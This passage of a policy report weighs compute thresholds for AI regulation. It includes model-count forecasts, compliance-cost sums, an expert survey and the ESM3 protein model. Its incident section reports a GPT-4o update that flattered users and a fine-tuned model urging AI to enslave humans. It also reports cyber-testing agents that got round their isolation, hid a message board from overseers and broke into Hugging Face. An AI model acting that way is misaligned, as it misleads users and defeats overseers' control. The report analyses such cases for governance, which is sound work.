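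These criteria are useful because a list of every worry would take staff away from the worst ones. But they also make the search for new hazards depend on the few people assigned to it, and accounts differ on whether OpenAI still has such a team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported the team's disbandment in July 2026 and that OpenAI denies this. The list is also changing again. In August the company said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

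### Five incidents and a contrast

The following cases, from 2025 and 2026, are not a random sample. Each became known because something went wrong or a researcher published a result, so they exclude hazards that nobody has noticed. A model counts here as above a general trigger if it exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, although the EU's duties began to apply only in August 2025, after three of the problems had come to light.

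#### Excessive agreeableness

On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing its shortened list, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took more than 10^25 operations, which would put it above the EU trigger.

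*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's mistake in releasing a model despite a warning from open-ended testing. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for agreeableness and gave more weight to the good results from its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users.

#### Emotional dependence

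OpenAI was already studying whether people become too attached to its chatbot. It mentions research on emotional well-being in its 2025 framework, but as work outside its list of hazards. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published an experiment in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most tended to report more loneliness and dependence, though loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it.

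In October OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. With about 800 million users a week, that is

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people.

OpenAI then added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. Research with outsiders and monitoring of real use found this problem. It develops over weeks, so no single conversation would have revealed it.

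#### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful advice and said that AI should enslave humans, even when the subject was unrelated to code. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none. When the examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for teaching, the effect disappeared, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the examples mattered more than the code.

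No developer's list named this hazard. The researchers did not work for OpenAI and needed only the fine-tuning service that it sold to customers. They also found a weaker version of the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in a model) for each token, or fragment of text. For this model, the published figures give

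6 × 32.5 billion × 23.5 trillion ≈ 4.6 × 10^24 operations,

which is less than half the EU threshold. Other researchers later produced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. The first demonstration was in a model above the trigger, but nothing about the hazard required one that large.

#### Sexualised images of real people

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the edited images publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, some of them apparently of children. xAI restricted the feature in January after victims and governments protested.

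Developers' lists of catastrophic risks did not include fake sexual images made with AI, but the hazard was already known, and the failure was in the safeguards against it. People had been making such images for years, and a US federal law of May 2025 had already made it a crime to publish them without consent.

xAI's main language models are above the trigger, but it is unclear whether the image generator was, because the company has not said how much compute it used to train it. xAI had signed the part of the EU's Code on systemic risks, but this did not prevent the episode. The European Commission opened its investigation under the Digital Services Act, which already imposed duties on X because of its number of users.

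#### Coordination among agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The models worked as agents, taking many steps on their own, and the company intended to keep most of them apart from each other and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got round both restrictions. They improvised a message board, shared discoveries, divided up work and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its own investigation, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on the board, roughly 700 of which joined the attack.

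OpenAI's list included cyberattack, and the research list included the ability to act without human direction over long periods and to undermine safeguards. The list did not mention hundreds of agents with separate tasks organising themselves. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and pursued whatever seemed useful to the group. Others adopted goals from messages they had no good reason to trust.

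The first sign came on 12 May, during training, when an agent left a note for others. Later that month, an internal team saw both the messages and forbidden internet access. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in the system that held the board. Security staff repaired the system, and testing resumed. The leaders responsible for that response did not know about the board or understand its significance. An alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate the agents, 68 days after the first note. By then, Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

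The model mainly responsible was for internal use only. OpenAI gives no figure for its scale but compares it to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its released models, so it was very probably above 10^25 operations. But size was not the only condition for extra duties. The processes in the *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal ones only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. A size-based trigger can therefore cover a model but have little effect if most of the duties begin at release.

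#### The contrast: cyber capability

Cyberattack had been on OpenAI's list since 2023, so the company knew what to look for when its models improved rapidly in 2026. Under its 2025 framework, a model could reach the critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In December 2025 the company was already assuming that new models could pose a high risk and was planning a council of experienced cyber defenders (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). In August 2026 it announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical level, and paused much of the related work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding on 1 September and called for stronger safeguards.

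This hazard was already known and considered important, and a way to measure it already existed, but preparation was still incomplete. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached a critical level, but it was still rewriting the framework when it announced that Astra might have reached that level.

| Case | On a list in force? | Above 10^25 operations? | Who found it? | Did being in scope help? |
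|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive agreeableness, April 2025 | No | Yes, by outside estimate | Expert testers had doubts; users after release | No duties yet |
| Emotional dependence, 2025 | No, though OpenAI was studying it | Yes, by outside estimate | OpenAI with academics; monitoring of use | No duties when first found |
| Misbehaviour after narrow training, February 2025 | No | One model yes, smaller ones no | Independent researchers | No duties yet |
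| Sexualised images, early 2026 | Not on developers' lists, but widely known | Unclear for the image generator | Users, victims and campaigners | No visible effect |
| Coordination among agents, July 2026 | Only in part | Very probably | Staff saw early signs; a security alert led to the investigation | No evidence that it helped detection |
| Rapid rise in cyber capability, 2026 | Yes | Very probably | Planned tests | The developer's own list prompted the tests |

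### How much the cases reveal about q

The number of unlisted hazards in the table depends on how broadly one reads a list. On a narrow reading, all five incidents involved something that no developer had named. On a broader reading, the coordinating agents and the misbehaviour after fine-tuning could fall under loss of control, and the sexualised images under the harm to fundamental rights that the EU's definition of systemic risk includes, which leaves two unlisted. A company that lists "loss of control" can claim to have anticipated almost anything a model does against instructions, but its staff would not have known from that label to look for messages between agents. For estimating q, a hazard should count as listed only if the entry would have led somebody to test for it.

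Most of these hazards are also not capabilities in the usual sense. Agreeableness is a tendency, dependence develops through use, and the fake images came from a familiar ability with poor safeguards. The agents' coordination is the clearest case of something only recent models could do well enough to cause serious trouble.

None of the incidents caused harm on the scale that OpenAI's 2025 framework calls severe, and no other AI incident is known to have done so. This is only weak evidence that q is small. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so there have been nearly four years of wide use without such a disaster. Suppose that each severe unlisted hazard would have caused visible harm in the year it appeared, and that the years are independent. The chance of four years without one is then

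(1 − q)^4,

or about 0.996 if q is 0.001 and about 0.66 if q is 0.1. Someone who began by thinking these two values equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of

0.66 / (0.66 + 0.996) ≈ 0.40.

After four years without an incident, the average estimate of q falls from about 0.05 to 0.04, and the expected benefit in the earlier invented example falls from $70 million to about $56 million a year. This changes the calculation very little, and would change it even less if models have become more dangerous over that time, because the early years would then be weak evidence of the present risk.

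The incidents are some evidence that surprises are common at lower levels of harm. Even leaving out the sexualised images, which were a known danger, four of the five came to light within eighteen months. We cannot tell from the record how often such a surprise grows into a catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident is the closest to a warning, since the same conduct directed at a hospital or a power company could have done much more damage.

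### Which duties could find a hazard nobody listed

The cases can show which kinds of activity brought a problem to somebody's attention, but not how well legal duties work, because so few were in force when these problems emerged. Developers did some of these activities voluntarily, and what they would have found without a legal duty does not count towards d.

Open-ended testing produced the early warning about GPT-4o. Testers who spend an hour with a model can notice that it is too agreeable, but they are unlikely to see dependence that takes weeks to form, or coordination that needs hundreds of agents at once. Longer trials with many users or many agents could reveal more, but they are more expensive and can be dangerous. In the July incident, the agents organised themselves during tests for a listed hazard, and better isolation would have been needed first.

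Monitoring of real use has a better record. It measured emotional dependence across millions of people, and user complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the GPT-4o update within days. Monitoring only released models would have missed the July incident, because the main model was never released. But OpenAI had records of the agents' written reasoning, and when it later searched them with automated monitors, it found that unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run. OpenAI had improved these monitors with the incident in mind, so the ones it had at the time might have caught less. Still, it now plans to use significantly more compute for such monitoring.

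In two of the cases somebody noticed the problem and the company did not act on it in time. The testers who doubted GPT-4o could not stop its release, and the team that saw the message board in May did not reach the people who needed to know. It helps to divide d into the chance that somebody notices a hazard and the chance that the developer then responds in time. If the first is 0.5 and the second is 0.4, then

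d = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2,

the figure in the earlier example. Raising the chance of a timely response to 0.8 would double d, and the trigger's expected benefit with it, without any improvement in testing. A rule could help by requiring that unexplained warnings reach someone with the authority to delay a release, and by protecting employees who raise them outside the company.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* allows incident reports from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press, and most of the problems in the table reached the developer through at least one of these. In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the incident on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and disclosed this a day later. A reporting duty that begins when a company learns of its model's involvement does not cover the days before that. A regulator that received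 reports from victims as well as developers could match the two sooner, whether or not the model was above a threshold.

Outside researchers found the hazard that was furthest from anyone's list. Betley and colleagues had no special permission from OpenAI and were free to follow up an odd result. OpenAI's own framework provides narrower access. The company commits to independent evaluation of its tracked categories when it judges that a release warrants it and suitable evaluators are available. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour in the July incident, but only after the attack. To find unlisted hazards earlier, outside researchers would need time with a model before release and freedom to choose their own questions. They already have that freedom with models whose weights are public, and as much time as they want after release, even when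 the model is far below any trigger.

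## How many harmless large models are caught, and at what cost

A general-capability trigger catches models because they are large, and most large models will never cause a disaster. In the earlier invented example, a severe unlisted hazard had a 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 chance of appearing in a covered model in a given year. If the trigger catches 50 models that year, the chance that any particular one is dangerous is 0.035 / 50, or about one in 1,400. Nearly every model caught is then harmless even when the trigger is worth having, so the objection has to be about cost. The cost is the right-hand side of the inequality, N × k, where N is the number of models caught in a year and k is the average cost of the duties for each. Researchers have counted and forecast N in some detail, but figures for k are hard to find.

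### Models above the thresholds today

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that might have. Only two of the 33 exceed 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose estimate Epoch AI marks as speculative. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so it omits more than a year of releases. A later Epoch AI summary gives Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26.

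These counts are rough because many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI calculates it from the sizes of the model and its training data when both are known. For many other models, it infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models of known compute. With an error that large, a model estimated at 2 × 10^25 could actually fall below the EU threshold. Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate and are on the list because of their performance and their developers' resources.

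Twelve companies made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site. Twelve is within that range, but the chairs meant companies whose models match the most advanced ones, and several of the twelve never had such a model. The chairs warned that the threshold might soon cover far more than the leading models, and cited estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years.

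The total cost depends on the number of companies as well as the number of models. A provider writes one safety framework for all its models, and the Code lets it reuse earlier risk assessments that still apply. A thirteenth company would therefore probably add more cost than a ninth model from OpenAI.

### Forecasts to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will pass each threshold. They begin with the total computing power used for AI. Past data suggested that it grows 6.3-fold a year, and a separate analysis of chip supply and investment suggested 3.4-fold. They give the second figure three times the weight of the first:

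(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1-fold growth a year.

They then assume that training released models takes 40% of this computing power in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of that year's training compute. The largest single run's share has varied widely, so they let it range from 5% to 50%. They run the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities and count the models above each threshold.

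The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The second and third columns are running totals, and the last counts only that year's new models.

| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
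| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The totals grow faster each year. The medians imply about 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026 and 48 in 2028.

When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, every actual count fell within the 90% interval. They had used data from the same years to set up the method, which weakens this test. The intervals also don't account for errors in the underlying database. Because the database covers only notable models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or very expensive, the forecasts are more likely to be too low, especially for thresholds far below the largest models.

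The number of models with legal duties could be lower or higher than the forecast. Some models will never reach the EU market, and it is unclear whether video generators count as general-purpose. The forecast also leaves out companies that modify somebody else's model, and the duties may apply to them too.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a forecast similar to Kumar and Manning's, based on investment in the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. By 2030 it projects 235, with scenarios from 61 to 528. The two forecasts are only partly independent, since both use Epoch AI's database.

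### A threshold tied to the largest training run

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that rises with the largest training run. If it covers every new model at least a tenth the size of that run, the median count stays at 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. A cutoff of about a third catches 6 to 8 models a year, and a cutoff of about a thirtieth catches 20 to 24.

A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest known training run, currently Grok 4, would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU's figure. Only six of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's list reach it. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate the threshold would rise to about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP within another year.

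Whether this is better than a fixed number depends, as Kumar and Manning note, on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from closeness to the largest models. For a known danger, the absolute amount seems more important, since the existence of a larger model doesn't make a smaller one safer. For an unlisted hazard, closeness to the frontier is probably the better guide, because a model far behind it mostly does things that other models have been doing in public for some time.

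A relative threshold is harder to administer, because the regulator must know the size of the largest run and one exceptional project could raise the threshold for everyone. Kumar and Manning suggest setting the threshold for three months at a time, based on the largest model at the start of the period. Developers would then at least know in advance whether a planned model was covered.

### What the duties cost

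There seems to be no published estimate of what the EU's systemic-risk duties cost per model. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) discuss costs only in general terms, arguing that disclosure is cheap because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. Reporting incidents costs a company nothing until an incident occurs, so that cost depends more on the number of incidents than on N.

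Testing is likely to be the largest expense. If ten specialists work on a model for six months and each costs $400,000 a year, the bill is

10 × 0.5 × $400,000 = $2 million,

before computing and outside evaluators. These figures are invented, but a full assessment of several risks could plausibly cost that much. A second model from the same family should cost less.

Regulators also have to pay for staff. The Code's chairs wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. With 48 new models in 2028, that would be about two people per model if the whole unit worked only on new models.

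Whether $1 million or $2 million is a heavy burden depends on the size of the project. The 2024 estimates of computing costs were about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26. These estimates fit the few figures developers have disclosed. Anthropic's CEO said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $25 million at the 2024 rate.

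Computing has probably become cheaper since then. Kumar and Manning use an analysis in which chips improve by a factor of 1.65 a year. If the price of renting a chip has stayed the same, two years of improvement at that rate would reduce the cost by a factor of 1.65², or about 2.7.

| Training run | Computing cost in 2024 | Rough computing cost in 2026 | $1 million of duties as a share of the 2026 cost |
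|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $7 million | $2.6 million | 39% |
| 10^26 | $70 million | $26 million | 4% |
| 5 × 10^26 | $350 million | $130 million | 0.8% |

These shares overstate the burden, because developers also spend a great deal on staff, data and earlier experiments. But the pattern should hold, and duties that a leading company would hardly notice could be a serious expense for a firm whose model is just above 10^25 FLOP.

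Heim and Koessler count the link between compute and cost as an advantage of compute thresholds, since large training runs come from companies that can afford extra duties. They also recognise that as computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, a fixed threshold covers developers with smaller budgets, and this is one of their reasons for considering raising it.

### The inequality with forecast numbers

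The invented example gave an expected benefit of $70 million a year. The table compares that benefit with the cost of the new models forecast for 2028, at three possible costs per model.

| Trigger | New models in 2028 | At $100,000 each | At $1 million each | At $5 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 48 | $4.8 million | $48 million | $240 million |
| Above 10^26 | 34 | $3.4 million | $34 million | $170 million |
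| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 15 | $1.5 million | $15 million | $75 million |

If the duties cost $100,000 per model, roughly the cost of notification and some paperwork, every trigger is easily worth it, but at $5 million none is. In between, the result depends on how many new models are forecast. At $1 million, the EU threshold is worth it at the median forecast of 48 new models in 2028, but not at the upper end of 105.

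The table gives all three triggers the same benefit. This favours the narrow ones, which catch fewer models and so have lower coverage. In the earlier example, each additional tenth of coverage was worth $10 million. Moving from the relative threshold to 10^25 adds 33 models and, at $1 million each, $33 million in costs, so it is worthwhile only if those models account for at least a third of the chance that a new hazard appears. That seems unlikely for models so far behind the leaders, unless dangerous abilities often develop independently of scale.

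Some duties, such as monitoring and incident reporting, continue after release, so their cost depends more on the cumulative number of models than on the number of new ones. If these duties cost $100,000 a year per model and all 165 models stay in use, they add $16.5 million a year.

### Suitable, necessary and not excessive

EU law requires measures to be proportionate, which courts usually assess in three steps. A measure must be suitable for its aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome measure would achieve the aim equally well. Its burden must not be excessive compared with its benefit. Courts give lawmakers wide discretion on technical questions, so a poorly chosen threshold could still be lawful. The test is useful here mainly because it separates objections that a single cost-benefit calculation would combine.

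A compute threshold easily meets the suitability requirement, because it only has to help achieve the regulation's aim, and a rough correlation between compute and danger is enough. But the duties it triggers must serve the same aim, so a threshold that leads only to tests for listed dangers is not suitable for finding unlisted ones.

The necessity of the 10^25 threshold is harder to show. A domain list burdens fewer developers, but it doesn't achieve the same aim, because it cannot cover a hazard until somebody adds it. Requiring every developer to report serious incidents would burden each of them little and would cover unlisted hazards, but only after the first harm. The strongest alternative is a higher or relative threshold, which keeps all the duties and applies them to fewer models. Defenders of 10^25 would have to show that covering the extra models adds meaningful protection. This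 is difficult because the AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the largest known training run is already 50 times the threshold.

The last step resembles the inequality, but it also accounts for the burden on each provider. A rule that is worthwhile overall can still be harsh on one start-up. The Code partly allows for this by matching the depth of assessment to the risk and by permitting simplified compliance for small and medium-sized companies, which may be exempt from some reporting.

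### The initial-filter reply

Heim and Koessler answer the objection by arguing that a compute threshold should not impose the full cost on every model it catches. In their design, the threshold serves mainly to show regulators which potentially risky models are coming and to make companies invest enough in understanding the risks. A developer above the threshold first notifies the regulator, then evaluates the model and assesses its risks, and the results determine which safeguards the model needs. They think most rules on AI should not depend on compute.

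They also expect the threshold to change. Regulators should raise it if they learn that the models it covers pose little risk. They can later add measures that are unavailable early on, such as capability tests to catch the most capable models and user numbers to catch the most widely used.

The saving can be large. If the first stage costs k₁ for every model, and a share p of models goes on to a second stage that costs k₂, the average cost is

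k = k₁ + p × k₂.

With invented costs of $200,000 for the first stage and $3 million for the second, and one model in five going on to the second stage, the average cost per model, k, is $800,000. The total for 48 models is about $38 million, compared with $154 million if every model went through both stages. This reduction is enough for a trigger that would otherwise fail the inequality to satisfy it.

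But the saving can reduce detection. The usual way to choose models for closer attention is to test for known dangers, and a model with an unlisted hazard may pass all those tests. Four in five models would then leave the process before anyone had tested them for other hazards. If this halves d, from 0.2 to 0.1, the expected benefit falls to $35 million, just below the cost. To catch unlisted hazards, the first stage therefore has to include some open-ended testing, and developers have to keep monitoring models that pass. Both raise k₁ above what it would be with notification alone.

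The reply also depends on what the law requires at the first stage. The revoked US executive order, which mainly required notification and reports, fits the design well. Heim and Koessler consider the EU AI Act mostly consistent with the design, but the Act requires much more at the outset. Under the Code, a provider must have its safety framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must also complete a full risk assessment before release.

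The most expensive safeguards depend on the results of the assessment. The Code requires further mitigation only if the provider finds the risks unacceptable, and it allows lighter evaluations at intermediate points. But every covered model must be assessed. That is reasonable for 15 models close to the frontier, but much harder to defend for the 33 others forecast for 2028, many of which will do little that older models could not. For those models, a duty to notify, report incidents and run a short evaluation would keep the regulator informed at a fraction of the cost.

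### Contesting the presumption

The AI Act lets providers argue that a model should not be classified as a systemic risk. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets, or will meet, the condition for high-impact capabilities. With the notification, it can submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties for systemic-risk models apply. The Commission can also designate models itself. A provider can ask it to reassess a designation, but only after six months and with new evidence, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 52*.

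No provider is publicly known to have used this right. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* states that the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. If the list is complete, a model above the threshold that is missing from it might be one whose provider used the right successfully.

The timing makes the right to contest the presumption difficult to use. A provider often knows before training ends that its model will pass 10^25 operations, so it may have to notify the Commission and make its case before it can test the finished model. Early notice makes compute attractive as a trigger, but it also makes the exemption harder to obtain. The Code's chairs asked for a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, a revised threshold, and enforcement limited to risks specific to the frontier.

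Clean results on the usual tests are also weak grounds for an exemption, since they show little about unlisted hazards. A better argument is that the model is clearly less capable than others that many people have used for a long time without serious harm. This doesn't prove the model is safe, but it makes a completely new hazard less likely. A provider can support the argument with ordinary benchmark results.

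### What specialists accept

Many specialists accept compute as a filter but not as a measure of danger. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 of the 379 experts they invited, in September and October 2024. Most of those invited belonged to an OECD expert network, and the rest were other AI researchers. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

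| Statement about training compute | Mean score |
|---|---|
| It should not be used alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk | 1.20 |
| Companies above a threshold should carry out additional risk assessments | 0.97 |
| They should notify an independent public body | 0.79 |
| Thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| They should notify the government | 0.65 |
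| Some thresholds should be defined by training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The experts disagreed most about the statement that some thresholds should use compute. Participants from the private sector gave using compute to select systems for scrutiny an average score of −0.17, while everyone else gave it 0.79. People who work for companies may understand the costs better or may not want to bear them, and the survey cannot show which.

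In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, 26 said compute thresholds should complement other kinds of thresholds. Three thought compute was enough by itself, and four strongly opposed using it.

These survey results describe opinion and don't show which models are dangerous. Schuett and colleagues did not directly ask whether thresholds were appropriate at all, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds were appropriate. Only 116 people finished the survey.

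Bommasani and colleagues reached a similar position after reviewing research and thresholds in other fields. They distinguish thresholds based on the developer, the cost of the model, the model's properties and its impact, and advise lawmakers to choose the kind that fits their purpose. For example, a rule against misuse of a particular ability should use tests of that ability, while a rule about widespread disruption should take into account how many people depend on the model. They think compute should not be used alone and may work best as an easily applied initial filter. Compute is only weakly linked to risk, and they also note that developers now put more of it into running models and that synthetic data makes training compute harder to count.

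The report also cautions against generic measures of company size. Small firms can build influential models, as DeepSeek did, while a large company from another industry may only be experimenting with AI. California's SB 53, passed later that year, nevertheless combines a compute threshold with a revenue test for some duties. Most of those duties are disclosures, so the law uses compute roughly as the report advised. The revenue test spares small firms much of the compliance cost, but it also exempts a small firm from those duties even if its model is dangerous.

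## Dangerous models that fall below the line

Like California's revenue test, a compute threshold leaves a gap, because it exempts every model trained with less compute, regardless of what it can do. Two kinds of exempt model cause concern. Specialist models, such as those that design proteins, can become very good in one domain with relatively little training. Some general models also stay under the threshold because their developers have found more efficient ways to reach abilities that used to require much larger training runs.

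### ESM3, a protein model in three sizes

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. ESM3 represents a protein's sequence, shape and function as tokens, much as a language model represents text (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*). During training, the developers hide some of the tokens and the model learns to predict them. A user can then enter partial information, such as part of a sequence or some keywords for the function, and the model fills in the rest. Hayes and colleagues used ESM3 to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one. Natural evolution took more than 500 million years to produce differences that large.

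Researchers can freely download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The company offers the two larger ones only through an online service with safety filters.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that the EU's systemic-risk duties ought to apply to ESM3 and find that they probably do not. One of their figures is wrong in a way that affects the argument. They write that training the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 operations. ESM3's dataset has 771 billion unique tokens, and at six operations per parameter per token, one pass through it with a model of that size takes

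6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 operations,

which is about 165 times less. Hayes and colleagues give the higher figure for the largest version, as does the website of EvolutionaryScale. Hayes (2025), the supplement to the journal version of the same paper, lists the compute for each size.

| Parameters | Tokens processed in training | Training compute | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|
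| 1.4 billion, shorter run | about 80 billion | 6.72 × 10^20 | No |
| 1.4 billion, longer run | about 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | No |
| 7.7 billion | about 550 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 | No |
| 98.5 billion | about 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes |

The revoked US order's biological threshold of 10^23 operations would have covered the largest ESM3, which the company keeps behind filters, but not the version that people can copy, whose training compute was at most 1/37 of the threshold. This was partly sensible, because Hayes and colleagues found that the larger models solved the hardest design problems more often. But a compute threshold doesn't account for who can use a model, which may matter as much as ability when a specialist model is dangerous. A threshold of about 10^21 would have caught the longer of the two small runs, but also many harmless academic projects.

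### Why the EU's rules miss it

The AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply only to general-purpose models. Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but it does not specify whether a wide range of tasks within protein biology is enough. Recital 98 suggests that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. This favours including ESM3, since all three of its sizes meet the parameter threshold.

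The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are narrower. To meet their main test, a model must be trained with more than 10^23 operations and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission first proposed 10^22 and raised the figure after a consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission's *General FAQ* says 10^23 operations is typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a large dataset. That may be true of language models, but a model the size of the small ESM3 would have to process about 12 trillion tokens to reach that figure.

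The language requirement excludes every version of ESM3. The Commission argues that models trained on language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of data gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Qureshi and colleagues reply that ESM3 can design proteins, predict their structure and identify their functions with little retraining, and that other software can build on all of these abilities. The guidelines' examples suggest that the Commission would not accept this argument. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* cites a model that took 10^24 operations to train but doesn't count as general-purpose because it only transcribes speech. The guidelines also exclude models that only simulate weather or other physical systems.

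However, the guidelines do not bind the courts, and their test allows exceptions. A model below 10^23 FLOP can still count as general-purpose if it displays significant generality, and a model above that threshold might not count. The Commission could therefore change its position on ESM3 without new legislation.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include a model's types of input and output, and gives biological sequences as an example. To designate ESM3, the Commission would first have to decide that it is a general-purpose AI model, because Recital 111 describes the power as applying to "a general-purpose AI model". It would then have to show equivalent capabilities or impact, although ESM3 cannot do most of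 what the leading language models do. As the law stands, the mention of biological sequences is probably more useful for designating a large language model that also handles such data.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies, which the EU could combine. The quickest would be for the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3. The Commission could also revise the guidelines by dropping the language requirement or adding a test for generality within one domain. The most robust remedy, though a slow one, would be for legislators to amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate a model that meets the Annex XIII criteria even if it is not general-purpose. The EU could also use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, though these do not yet list biological AI models.

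The corrected compute figure weakens the case for only dropping the language requirement. The Commission's test would then cover the largest ESM3 but still miss the other two sizes, including the one that researchers can download. To cover that version, the Commission would need to use the exception for models below 10^23, a separate threshold for biological models, or a test based on what the model can do.

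### Whether specialist tools add to the danger

These legal gaps matter much less if specialist models do not make attacks more likely. Concern about them grew after an experiment in 2022. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that a company's small model for finding medicines could also propose thousands of toxic molecules, some of them known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and turning a design into a weapon takes much more work.

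Specialists disagree about how much designs contribute to real danger. According to Qureshi and colleagues' summary, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025) that today's biological tools are highly capable but unlikely to add to the risk in practice. They also noted that few robust models exist for assessing this risk. Other researchers, including a RAND team in the same year, think AI is very likely to help attackers substantially. Some of this research concerns language models, so it does not directly settle the question for tools like ESM3.

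Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Suppose each step has a 0.5 chance of success and every step must succeed. The chance of the whole attack is then 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. If a tool raises the chance at four of the steps to 0.6, the total becomes

0.5^3 × 0.6^4 ≈ 1.6%,

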